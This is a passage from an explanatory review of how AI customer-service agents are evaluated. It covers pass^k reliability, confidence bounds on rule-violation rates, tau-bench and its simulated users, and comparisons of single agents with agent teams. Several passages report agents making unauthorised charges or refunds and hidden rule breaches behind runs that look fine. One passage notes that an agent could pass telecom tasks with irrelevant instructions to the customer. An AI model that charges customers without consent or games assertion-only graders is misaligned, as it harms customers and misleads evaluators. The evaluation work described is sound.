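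Average pass^k also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance of solving every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it had always solved the same 61% of tasks and never the others, pass^8 would have been 61%. GPT-4o therefore probably solved some tasks reliably and was erratic on many others. Erratic failures are harder to anticipate than failures on a fixed set of tasks, which a developer can investigate.

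*The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) presents Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which also grades the records an agent leaves behind and tests whether it can succeed twenty times in a row. Even an agent that succeeds in 97% of independent runs would have only a 54% chance of doing so.

### How many runs a rare violation needs

A team can complete many test runs without a violation and still break rules in later use. If it breaks a rule in a proportion v of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n runs is (1 − v)^n. A team that breaks the rule in 3% of its runs therefore has a chance of 0.97^100, or about 5%, of completing 100 runs without a violation. So 100 runs without a violation give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3% on the violation rate. At that rate, an airline that makes 10,000 rebookings could still face 300 unauthorised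 charges.

After n runs with no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 300 such runs to lower the limit to 1% and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. A single violation in 100 runs raises the limit from 3% to about 4.7%.

Running this many conversations is often affordable. Yao and colleagues paid about 61 cents per retail conversation in 2024 for the agent and the simulated user together, so 3,000 runs would cost about $1,830 at that price. Finding enough different situations is harder. If an agent charges too early only when the customer asks for a price in a particular way, repeating a task in which nobody asks for a price will never reveal the error. One run of each of a hundred relevant tasks is therefore better evidence than a hundred runs of one task, although repeating one task gives a better estimate of pass^k for that task.

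### When the customer also acts

In τ-bench, the customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose customers also have tools. For example, the agent can enable roaming in the company's database, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone. The paper models this as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent and the customer share one world but each sees only part of it. They take turns to speak or act, and both receive the same reward.

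A program builds the tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with a function that creates it, the tool calls that fix it, and an assertion, such as "the phone has service". Combining faults gave 2,285 tasks, of which Barres and colleagues used 114. The program confirms that the fixes solve each task and that the task stays unsolved if any fix is left out. This removes much of the guesswork of writing tasks by hand. However, the telecom score depends only on the assertions, so an agent could tell the customer to change an unrelated setting and still pass.

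Barres and colleagues compared conversations between an agent and a simulated user to a solo mode, in which the agent got a written summary of the problem and controlled all the tools, including the user's. When the agent had to guide the user instead, the success rate fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. In a third mode, the agent still had to guide the user but received the full list of necessary tool calls. Success was higher than in ordinary conversations, so working out what to do was also part of the difficulty. In ordinary conversations, success fell almost to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

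Communication explains only part of the drop. In solo mode, the agent's summary also included the criteria for success. The simulated user also made mistakes. Two annotators reviewed each of 50 telecom conversations and found user errors in eight, three of which made the task impossible to complete. Errors that made the task impossible could account for about six points of the drop. They were more common where the user had no tools, occurring in 12% of retail conversations and 13% of airline conversations. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rate in telecom to the user's tools, because a simulated phone determines what the user can see and do.

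The result is good evidence that guiding a customer is difficult, but much weaker evidence about teams of capable agents. The comparison resembles one between a single agent and a team, since one agent either has all the tools or splits them with the simulated user. But the simulated user is deliberately a weak partner, which reacts to requests and doesn't plan.

### Separating consistency from success

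Pass^k combines how often an agent succeeds with how much its runs differ. An agent that always fails and one that often succeeds but never eight times in a row can both have a pass^8 of zero, although the first is entirely predictable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure these properties separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested single agents on 15 models, with five runs per task. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed an earlier audit.

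The twelve metrics cover four properties. Consistency is whether repeated runs have similar outcomes, actions and costs. Robustness is how much of its success an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks constraints and how serious the breaches are.

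To measure the consistency of outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues take the variance of a task's results, p(1 − p), and divide it by 0.25, the highest value it can have. Subtracting the result from 1 gives

consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

where p is now the observed success rate on that task. Six successes in eight runs give 0.25, an even split gives 0, and eight failures give 1. The February preprint used a faulty version that gave zero to every task whose runs were not unanimous, which the team corrected after readers pointed it out. With only five runs, some agreement is luck: an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2.

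An agent can score high on consistency by failing reliably. On Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which presents the study's results, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80. Another agent succeeds 66.5% of the time but has an outcome consistency of only 0.69, so a buyer who compared only consistency would choose the less accurate agent.

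Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity, with minor, medium and serious violations counting 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They leave it out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. The safety score has some of the same weakness, since an agent with a serious violation in 1% of its runs and one with a minor violation in 4% would both score 0.99. It is therefore better to read the violation rate and the severity separately.

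Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in every run but in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools, but many were sensitive to rewording of the task. Newer models broke fewer constraints, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

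The gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how the study measures reliability. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and every agent on the tracker scores at least 0.84 on it, which leaves little room to improve. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable, so more accurate agents do tend to be more reliable. The finding that agents often get different results on the same task doesn't depend on the averaged overall score.

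The safety results are also less certain than the consistency results. A model grader identified the violations, which Rabanser and colleagues list as a limitation, and the sample is small, with five runs of 26 airline tasks, or 130 runs per model. If none of those runs contained a serious violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of serious violations would be 2.3%, assuming the runs are independent. If violations depend mainly on the task, the effective sample is closer to 26 and the limit closer to 11%.

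### Current scores

Sierra reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the original airline, retail and telecom tasks in a single run. It also reports that the best score among voice agents, which do the tasks by speaking, rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for text agents.

The newer banking test is harder. Its agent has to search 698 documents for information about products and internal procedures, and an average task draws on 18.6 of them and takes 9.5 tool calls. When Sierra released it in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. The ratio of pass^4 to pass^1 rose from 36% to 55%, which suggests that the newer model succeeds more consistently as well as more often.

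At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the highest score, 51.3%, on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the same test. Grok 4.6 had 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 had 50.5%, so the three are too close to rank. The test made up 14% of the general Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June, but the current index consists of nine other tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Some of the newest models may therefore have no score on the banking test, and current models may be able to score higher than these three.

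### What simulated users cannot show

More runs make these scores more precise, but only for the simulated user in the test. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent throughout. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people, gave more of their information at the start, and tended to change course instead of objecting when the agent made a mistake. On a scale of similarity to human users from 0 to 100, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The agent also succeeded more often with simulated users than with people.

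A helpful simulated customer can do part of the agent's job. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), the simulated user gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes a step the task was meant to test. The score is unaffected because the final database is the same either way. In safety tests, if simulated customers almost always accept the price, an agent that charges their cards too early will rarely cause a visible problem, and a score based on the final state will remain high.

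Simulated users can make an agent seem more or less successful than it is with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulation overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so evaluators can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount. Changing the model that played the user moved the success rate by up to nine percentage points, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar agents. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a good average score could hide worse service for some customers.

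Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user can reason badly or forget things, but argue that real customers do too and that agents should cope with it. This is reasonable, but a simulated user also needs to make the same mistakes as real customers, about as often. Using a more capable model doesn't reliably fix this, since Zhou and colleagues found that such models were not consistently more realistic users. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with humans is also limited, because the participants were paid to play a customer from written instructions and an unauthorised charge would not have cost them anything.

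## Experiments comparing agent teams with single agents

The tests in the τ-bench family have a single agent serve the customer, so they cannot show whether an airline would do better with a team. Finding out requires comparing a team with a single-agent baseline. The main difficulty is that a team usually uses more tokens. Three agents that each read messages, think, and write to one another may use several times as many as one agent would. If the team then succeeds more often, the reason may be the division of labour or the extra thinking, which might have helped a single agent just as much.

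### An early comparison with unequal resources

Shu and colleagues at Amazon Web Services published an early comparison in December 2024. They wrote 30 scenarios each for travel planning, mortgages and software development. Each scenario has a description of what the user wants, an opening message and a list of assertions. In one, a user from Denver wants a return flight to Rochester, Minnesota, a hotel room for the week, and an estimate of the total cost to compare with his $2,500 budget.

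User-side assertions cover what the user can observe, such as whether Anderson is told that his flight is booked. System-side assertions cover what the user can't observe, such as which tools the agents call and in what order. In this scenario, the agents must search for flights before booking one so that Anderson can see the options. A run passes only if all assertions of both kinds are true. GPT-4o judges the assertions, and its verdicts mostly agreed with those of human graders.

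A language model also simulates the tools, generating search results and booking confirmations consistent with earlier ones. With no real database to compare at the end, as there is in τ-bench, the evaluation relies entirely on the assertions. The simulated user gets at most five turns.

In the most successful team, the supervisor and all the specialists used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The single agent used the same model and had all the specialists' tools.

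| | Travel | Mortgages | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assertions true: team | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| All assertions true: single agent | 60% | 80% | 53% |
| User-side assertions true: team | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| User-side assertions true: single agent | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| System-side assertions true: team | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| System-side assertions true: single agent | 67% | 83% | 60% |
| Average wait per turn: team | 31 s | 24 s | 169 s |
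| Average wait per turn: single agent | 14 s | 9 s | 53 s |

The team passed 27 of 30 scenarios in each domain, while the single agent passed 18 in travel, 24 in mortgages and 16 in software. With so few scenarios, the standard error of each difference is about ten percentage points. The gaps of 30 points in travel and 37 in software are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the ten-point gap in mortgages could easily be.

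Shu and colleagues wrote the assertions for the team and then adapted them for the single agent. Some changes kept the meaning, as when "flight agent books tickets" became "travel agent books tickets", but others changed the requirement. The code agent had to deliver its code to the software agent, while the single agent had to deliver its code to the user, so it could fail if it wrote good code and tested it without delivering it first. This matters most in software, where a scenario has 7.5 assertions on average, compared with 4.6 in travel and 4.0 in mortgages. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the single agent was also 33 points behind on the user-side assertions in both travel and software, and those describe only what the user sees.

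Shu and colleagues attribute the gap to specialization. The travel domain has 52 tools, which the team divides among nine specialists, each with its own instructions. The single agent had to choose among all 52 and more often picked the wrong tool or made up the details it passed to a tool. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't hold computation equal, so it can't separate the benefit of specialization from the benefit of using more computation. The models also date from 2024, and a current model might handle all 52 tools on its own.

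Whether a team outperforms a single agent also depends on which team and which agent are compared. Shu and colleagues ran their own framework and a popular open-source one with the same models: a slightly older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the supervisor and Claude 3 Sonnet as the specialists. Their framework passed 87% of the scenarios in travel, 90% in mortgages and 77% in software. The open-source framework passed 50%, 63% and 40%, below the single agent in every domain, although the single agent used a newer model.

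The team's users waited 2.2 to 3.2 times as long for each reply as the single agent's users. Using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku for the specialists shortened the waits to 24, 18 and 125 seconds but lowered the success rates to 80%, 83% and 87%. Applying the airline's Pareto analysis to success and waiting time puts the all-Sonnet team, the Haiku team and the single agent on the frontier in every domain. The team with Claude 3 Sonnet specialists is not on the frontier in any domain, because another team was always faster and at least as successful.

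Shu and colleagues also tested a way for the supervisor to pass on code without rewriting it. The system labels each block of code that a specialist sends, and the supervisor can forward the label. The system then restores the full text before the next specialist reads the message. In software, this raised the success rate from 73% to 90%, a difference of five scenarios, and cut the supervisor's communication time from 49 to 35 seconds per turn. However, users waited 169 seconds instead of 160. The specialists apparently took about 22 seconds more, perhaps because they were doing work that the failed runs had skipped. Whether the change made the team more efficient therefore depends on whether the evaluator measures the supervisor's communication time or the user's wait.

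### Equal limits on thinking

A fairer comparison gives both sides the same resources. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent should in principle do at least as well under those conditions. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent has read and worked out, and M the messages that the members of a team send each other. Since the agents produce M from C, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

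I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the material they came from, and they may contain less, as when the flight agent in the rebooking left out the fares. It follows that the lowest achievable error rate with C is no higher than with M. Given everything in C, an agent could always write the team's messages to itself and then decide as the team would have.

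The argument applies to ideal readers, but real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, so an agent that reads a good summary may do better than one that reads everything. Tran and Kiela accept this and predict that teams will catch up when the single agent uses its context poorly or when the team uses more compute.

One study tested four models on questions that require combining several facts, giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens. At a limit of 100 tokens, which is too low for useful reasoning, the single agent averaged 29% and a team whose members debated averaged 37%. At 500 tokens, the single agent was slightly ahead, at 39% to 38%. At every limit above the lowest, the single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best.

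However, systems with the same limit may not use it equally. With Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the single agent's visible reasoning stopped well short of its limit, while the teams, which make several calls, produced more. Some of the teams' apparent gains may therefore come from extra reasoning. The tasks also involve no customer, tools or changes to the outside world, so they test only one part of what a rebooking team does.

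### Equal token caps on connected tasks

In *MAC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare four team systems with a single agent on 48 tasks in business operations and software engineering. They built the tasks from parts that depend on one another, because agents working on unrelated parts have little to coordinate. In one task, 48 households each need a suitable flat, a settled account, an appointment to collect the keys and a matching handover pack. Moving a household to another flat can change its fee, where it collects the keys and which officer it meets.

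Each task has a time limit of two hours and a cap of 5, 10 or 15 million tokens, which covers the input and output of every model call by every agent. The single agent follows ReAct, a common design that alternates between reasoning and acting. Progress is the average share of a task's goals that a system achieves. A task counts as solved only if the system achieves all the goals and leaves protected records and existing functions intact.

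| | Progress, GPT-6 Luna | Tasks solved, GPT-6 Luna | Progress, DeepSeek-Flash | Tasks solved, DeepSeek-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 17.7% | 2 | 21.9% | 3 |
| Meta-Team | 22.6% | 3 | 23.9% | 2 |
| Superagent | 9.7% | 1 | 7.7% | 0 |
| Magentic-One | 6.5% | 0 | 7.6% | 0 |
| AOrchestra | 5.4% | 0 | 6.0% | 0 |

Three of the four teams made much less progress than the single agent. Meta-Team made the most progress with both models, but its lead is small and uncertain. With DeepSeek-Flash, it did better than the single agent on 15 tasks, worse on 13 and equally well on 20. Its average lead was 2.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.1 to 10.1. Meta-Team had also adapted itself on separate practice tasks before the test. This preparation did not count toward the caps, which apply only to individual runs.

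The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. With DeepSeek-Flash, Meta-Team achieved 46% of the goals in project management, compared with 32% for the single agent. In financial management, Meta-Team achieved only 8%, compared with 31% for the single agent. Each kind of work has only eight tasks, each run once, but the single agent also did better in financial management with GPT-6 Luna.

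Between 34 and 44 of each system's 48 runs ended because the tokens ran out. The results therefore show how far each system gets on a fixed allowance, but are weak evidence of which would do best with a larger one. The number of model calls is a poor measure of token use. AOrchestra made a median of 995 calls per task and Superagent made 132, but both used about 15 million tokens.

### Equal numbers of steps

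*MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits physical actions instead of tokens. Its agents see a simulated home through a camera and do chores, such as laying a table or putting food in the fridge. Each action, such as walking to a room or picking up a plate, counts as one step. On 96 tasks, a single agent gets 60 steps and each member of a pair gets 30.

The second agent raised the success rate for ten of the 15 models, made no difference for two and lowered it for three. Qwen3-VL-32B gained the most, rising from 58% to 80%. Most of the other changes are small enough to be due to chance, such as GPT-5-mini's increase from 87 completed tasks to 88.

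Liu and colleagues measure efficiency by the area under a curve that shows how much of the task is complete after each step, so a system scores higher if it makes progress early. Adding a second agent lowered this score for seven of the 15 models, including three whose success rate went up. With GPT-5.4, success rose from 85% to 90% while efficiency fell from 0.79 to 0.73. However, the score counts both agents' steps, although the two act at the same time. A pair uses up its 60 steps in 30 rounds, so it may finish the chores sooner than a single agent even with a lower efficiency score.

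Under the same total limit, adding agents raised the success rate only up to a team of four. Teams of one to five Qwen3-VL-32B agents succeeded on 58%, 80%, 83%, 84% and 74% of the tasks, and their efficiency was highest with two agents. Pairs of this model that could not communicate succeeded on 58% of the tasks, the same as one agent, so the second agent's extra carrying capacity (each agent can carry two objects) does not by itself explain why pairs did better.

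Communication uses tokens, which the step limit does not count. Pairs of Qwen3-VL-32B agents that exchanged messages used about 4,700 tokens per step, and pairs that did not used about 3,000. If an agent working alone needs roughly as many tokens per step as a member of a pair that does not communicate, it could take about 93 steps with the tokens the communicating pair used in 60. Liu and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that a second agent can help when the number of actions is limited, but weaker evidence that a team is a better use of the same money.

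### Which tasks suit a team

Kim and colleagues ran a larger comparison, covering 260 combinations of model, test and design. They kept the instructions and tools the same for a single agent and four kinds of team, and gave the single agent more rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone. Across all six tests, the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agents, but this average combines very large differences in both directions.

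In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63% and the single agent scored 35%. One agent could study the news while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a test of making objects in Minecraft, the single agent scored 57% and the teams scored between 17% and 35%. A typical task is to look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object. A team would assign one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although any agent could look up the recipe immediately and all of them could already see the inventory.

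The remaining tests showed smaller differences. The best team scored 9% higher than the single agent in web browsing and 6% higher in office tasks. In software fixing, every team scored lower than the single agent, by 2% to 15%. These are relative differences, so the 6% in office tasks is a rise from 63% to 66%. The software and terminal tests used only 20 tasks per combination, so individual results on those tests can be off by 20 percentage points.

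Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The rule matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and test in software and terminal work. However, the effect behind it was no longer statistically significant when they accounted for results from the same test being related. The rule also has exceptions, including the office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time. In Shu and colleagues' travel scenarios, the single agent passed 60% and the team passed 90%. That team had specialized instructions, and the budgets were not equalized, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a single agent's success rate above 45% is not enough reason for an airline to reject a team.

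It is also unclear how equal Kim and colleagues' budgets were. They state that they matched all systems at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but also that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. Those multiples exactly match the differences in turns, with an average of 7.2 turns for a single agent and 44.3 for the most elaborate team, so it is safest to read them as multiples of turns. The paper also reports that a single agent achieves three to five times as much success per token as a communicating team. That is hard to reconcile with equal token use, because their success rates were nearly the same, at 45% to 48%.

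### How the choice of limit changes the result

How systems compare can depend on the time limit. In *RoboTeam*, Fan, Xie and colleagues (2026) had agents control between 4 and 16 simulated robot arms on 36 long jobs, such as building a picture from coloured cubes. The simulated world keeps moving while the agents think. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent in charge of all the arms completed 14 jobs within six hours, and three kinds of team each completed 22 or 23. After 24 hours, the four systems had each completed between 27 and 29. When Fan and colleagues repeated some of the jobs, the total changed by one or two, so only the difference at six hours is larger than the variation between runs.

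The teams were faster than the single agent but used more tokens. On the largest jobs, the median time was 22 hours for the single agent and 5.5 hours for a team with a controller and one worker per arm. That team used 1.9 times as many tokens as a team that created helpers only when there was work to share, and the single agent used the fewest. A team is the better choice when a factory needs the work the same day, but a single agent would complete about as many jobs with fewer tokens if the factory can wait until the next day.

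A limit on steps can have a similar effect. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), single agents that operate a computer soon stop improving as they take more actions, while the team keeps improving. A test with a low step limit would have missed most of the team's advantage. This is the opposite of Tran and Kiela's result, where teams were ahead only at the lowest limit. The tasks probably explain the difference, because a long computer task has more separate work for additional agents to do than a question that needs several facts in sequence.

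Teams can also cost less than single agents. *RobotUse* (2026) compares a team with a single agent that has the same model, tools and instructions but does all the work in one conversation. The team succeeded in 54 of 120 runs at $0.51 per run, and the single agent succeeded in 49 at $1.22. The cost per success was about $1.14 for the team and $2.99 for the single agent. The difference in success could be due to chance, but the difference in cost is large. The single agent used 2.9 million tokens per run and the team 0.6 million, because a model has to process its conversation again at every call, and the single agent's conversation contained all the work.

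A system can use more tokens than another and still cost less. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes two systems that write reports on why a product test failed. The single agent took about 40 seconds and $0.07 per report, and the team took about 130 seconds and $0.15. The single agent used more tokens in total, but most of them were cached input, meaning text that the provider had already processed and charges less to reuse. The team cost more because it produced more new text. In Fan and colleagues' tests, at least 90% of the input tokens were cached for every system, so a raw token count can greatly overstate what a run costs.

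All these comparisons depend on both sides doing the same tasks. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as team runs, but the two groups did different work. The single agents mostly handled decisions about maintenance orders, the most token-intensive kind of task in the collection, so the difference doesn't show that teams use fewer tokens on the same task. The team runs also took the longest, so token counts alone did not reflect running time.

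For the airline, waiting time and money are probably the limits that matter, because a customer is on the line and the provider charges for usage. A rebooking is short and mostly sequential, so it resembles the crafting tasks more than the financial research. A team would need another advantage to justify the wait, such as specialists that use their own tools more reliably or a second agent that checks for the customer's consent before a charge.

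### What the comparisons measure about safety

These experiments offer little evidence on whether such a check works. Tran and Kiela, Kim and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues measure success, cost and various errors, but not whether the agents broke a rule. Fan and colleagues' results are slightly more relevant, because they count accidents such as dropped objects even when the agents later put them right. With the team that created its own helpers, 34% of steps went wrong at least once. The rate was similar for the single agent and the other teams, so dividing the arms among several agents had little effect on how often steps went wrong.

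MAC-Bench has a gate that rejects solutions that alter things they should have left alone, even if they meet every goal. Chen and colleagues tested the scoring by modifying a correct solution to a programming task so that it altered existing error information it should have preserved. The solution still met all five goals, so progress stayed at 100%, but the grader rejected it. In the main comparison, the share of solved tasks combines this gate with the goals, and no system solved more than three tasks, so we can't tell from it whether teams do more damage than single agents.

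Shu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how often a run looks fine to the customer although something went wrong behind the scenes. In such a run, all the user-side assertions hold but a system-side assertion, which can check compliance with rules among other things, fails. Subtracting the overall successes from the user-side successes gives the number of these runs. Across the three domains, the team had 7 among the 88 runs that looked fine (8%), and the single agent had 6 among 64 (9%), so these hidden failures were about equally common.

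The counts may be off by a run or so. For one of the other teams, the published overall success rate is 90% and the system-side rate is 87%, which is impossible if a run has to pass both kinds of assertion. The scores also don't distinguish between kinds of hidden failure, which could include charging a card without consent or calling a tool with the wrong date.

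## Measurements of how agents share work and communicate

Comparing a team with a single agent shows which does better, but not what each team member contributed. When three agents handle a rebooking, one may do all the work while the others wait, or two may run the same search. Several recent measures use the trace to identify which agent took each action, which actions led to the result, and which the team could have skipped.

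### Causal contribution in AgentWorld

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of 3 to 20 agents into an online role-playing game. People wrote 100 of the tasks, and a language model generated 100 variants. In each round, every agent makes one tool call, such as moving, crafting an item, handing something over or sending a chat message. Agents can't see each other's observations or reasoning, so they have to coordinate by chat. At the end, a program checks whether the team reached the goal.

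In the first task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff from five sticks and a bead. The wizard already has the bead. The lumberjack has to supply at least two logs, because each log yields four sticks. The woodworker turns the logs into sticks, and the wizard makes the staff.

The paper's measure, causal collaboration effectiveness (CCE), is the share of all the team's actions that helped to bring about the success. A language model, GPT-4.1, first picks out the actions that directly achieved the goal, in this case crafting the staff. It then goes back through the trace one round at a time and marks every action that enabled an action it has already marked. Making the sticks enabled the staff, handing over the logs enabled the sticks, and cutting the wood enabled the handover. Chat messages count as well if they helped. The result is a graph in which arrows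 lead from each action to the ones it enabled. If C is the set of actions with a path to the success, including the final actions themselves, and T is the set of all actions, then

CCE = |C| / |T|

In one run of the staff task, 12 of the agents' 27 actions contributed, so the CCE was 44%. A failed run scores 0.

Shu, Zhang and colleagues introduced the measure because a team can pass a task even if one agent does all the work. They designed their tasks to need several agents. But suppose the wizard also had an axe and could make sticks. It might produce the staff alone in nine rounds while the other two agents waited. The program would pass this run, because it checks only whether somebody holds a staff. Waiting is also a tool call, so the team would have taken 27 actions, 9 of which contributed, giving a CCE of 33%. A team of N agents in which only one does useful work scores about 1/N.

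This property depends on every agent having to act in every round. In a system where idle agents make no calls, the wizard's run would score 9/9, or 100%, the score meant for perfect efficiency. A CCE of 33% can also come from three agents that each waste two thirds of their actions. To tell these cases apart, Shu, Zhang and colleagues also calculate each agent's contributing share. It would be 100%, 0% and 0% when the wizard works alone, and 33% for each agent when all three are equally wasteful.

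CCE also doesn't compare the team's route with a shorter one. If the lumberjack gave the logs to the wizard, who used an idle round to pass them on to the woodworker, the extra handover would count as a contribution. The score for the staff run would rise from 12/27 to 13/27, even though the detour didn't help the team.

The averages need some care too, because they include the zeros for failed runs. Dividing the average CCE by the success rate gives the average for successful runs alone:

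| Model | Success rate | CCE, all runs | CCE, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 38% | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.13 | 0.63 |

Shu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that less than a third of all actions contribute even with the best model, and that DeepSeek's agents waste nearly 88% of theirs. This is misleading because failed runs score zero by definition, and most of DeepSeek's runs failed. In its successful runs, about 63% of actions contributed, slightly more than with Gemini. For four of the five models, the average over all runs is therefore nearly proportional to the success rate. The exception is Muse-Glimmer, which succeeded about as often as GPT-5 Mini, but only a third of its actions in successful runs contributed.

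These figures rely on GPT-4.1's judgments, which were fairly consistent with those of a person who labelled 84 actions and agreed on 69 of them. However, GPT-4.1 was instructed to count any action that was even somewhat helpful as useful, so the true share of useful actions is probably lower.

### Routing and rounds in DecArena

Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2026), in *DecArena*, study teams without a supervisor. They spread tools across networks of 10 to 1,000 agents, each of which knows only its own tools and its immediate neighbours. One agent receives a task, such as applying two tools to a piece of text and merging the results, and has to find the tools' owners by sending requests from neighbour to neighbour. Each tool's output depends on a secret key, so an agent can't guess it, and a program can check every intermediate result exactly without a model grader.

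The collaboration score covers the required tools that belong to other agents. It averages three shares: the tools that the team asked for, the tools whose results came back, and the tools for which the final submission contains the correct output. The efficiency score is also an average of three parts. They cover how many times agents handled the task, how many neighbours an agent contacted each time it forwarded a request, and how many rounds the run took compared with an ideal reference:

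ideal rounds = 1 + the sum, over the stages of the task, of 2 × (distance to the farthest tool in that stage)

The distance is doubled because the request has to travel out and the result has to travel back.

For example, suppose a task needs tools A and B, and then tool C to merge their outputs. A and C belong to neighbours of the starting agent, and B belongs to an agent two steps away. The team can fetch A and B at the same time, so the first stage takes the four rounds needed for B, and the second takes the two needed for C. Adding one round for the start gives an ideal of 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 rounds.

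Now suppose the team takes 10 rounds. All three owners return a result, but the starting agent sends C the wrong text, so C's output is wrong. This gives

collaboration = (3/3 + 3/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 89%

round efficiency = 7/10 = 70%

The reference count is 3, for the starting agent plus the two steps to the farthest tool. If agents handled the task 12 times, the first part of efficiency is therefore 3/12, or 25%. If each forwarding agent contacted two neighbours on average, the second part is 1/2, or 50%. With a third part of 70%, the overall efficiency is (25 + 50 + 70)/3, or about 48%.

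The run fails because its final answer is wrong, but it scores 89% on collaboration. Together, these results show a developer that the agents found the right tools and that the mistake came later. The efficiency score is harder to interpret because its reference for visits covers only the path to the farthest tool. Even a faultless run can score below 100% when the tools lie in different directions.

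### Redundant work in successful teams

Many tests of teamwork force agents to cooperate. In *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), two agents prepare dishes together in a simulated kitchen. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 94% at the easiest of six levels to 4% at the hardest. If neither agent can finish a dish alone, a successful run shows that they cooperated at least a little, but not how well they cooperated.

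*Beyond Task Success*, presented at ICML 2026, adds kitchens in which either agent can finish the task alone, so a second agent is useful only if it saves effort. The study pairs models from three families, varies which model plays which role, and uses a verifier to guide the agents' actions. It also uses the trace to check whether the partner responded to requests in time. If one cook asks for a chopped onion, waits, and then chops it without help, the pair still finishes the dish, but the request went unfulfilled and the cook wasted time waiting.

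High success often came with redundant actions, delayed or unfulfilled requests, and corrections by the verifier. The results also depended strongly on which model had which role. Prompting agents to think about what their partner knows and intends improved some measures but didn't reliably remove the problems. The test setup may explain some of this, because *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* warns that the software around the models can significantly affect results in this kitchen.

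A similar pattern appears when agents work with people. *Who Is Helping Whom?* paired agents with human participants and with models of human players in the related game Overcooked. These teams scored consistently low on how much the partners relied on each other's actions, whereas earlier work had taken high task scores as a sign of cooperation.

An earlier measure, the unnecessary path ratio from *GEMMAS* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025), captures redundancy in the routes that information takes between agents. It uses a graph of which agents pass their output to which others. A path through the graph counts as necessary if at least half of the agents on it gave the correct answer, and the ratio is the share of all paths that are unnecessary. On a set of school mathematics problems, two teams had similar accuracy (85.6% and 87.4%) but ratios of 0.40 and 0.08, respectively.

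The ratio partly depends on how many agents were right, so this large difference is not purely a difference in redundancy. A path on which one agent corrects two others counts as unnecessary because only one of the three gave the correct answer, even if the correction made the run succeed. One of the four agents in each team also had to propose wrong solutions to test the others, which makes some paths look unnecessary by design.

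### Whether better scores predict better results

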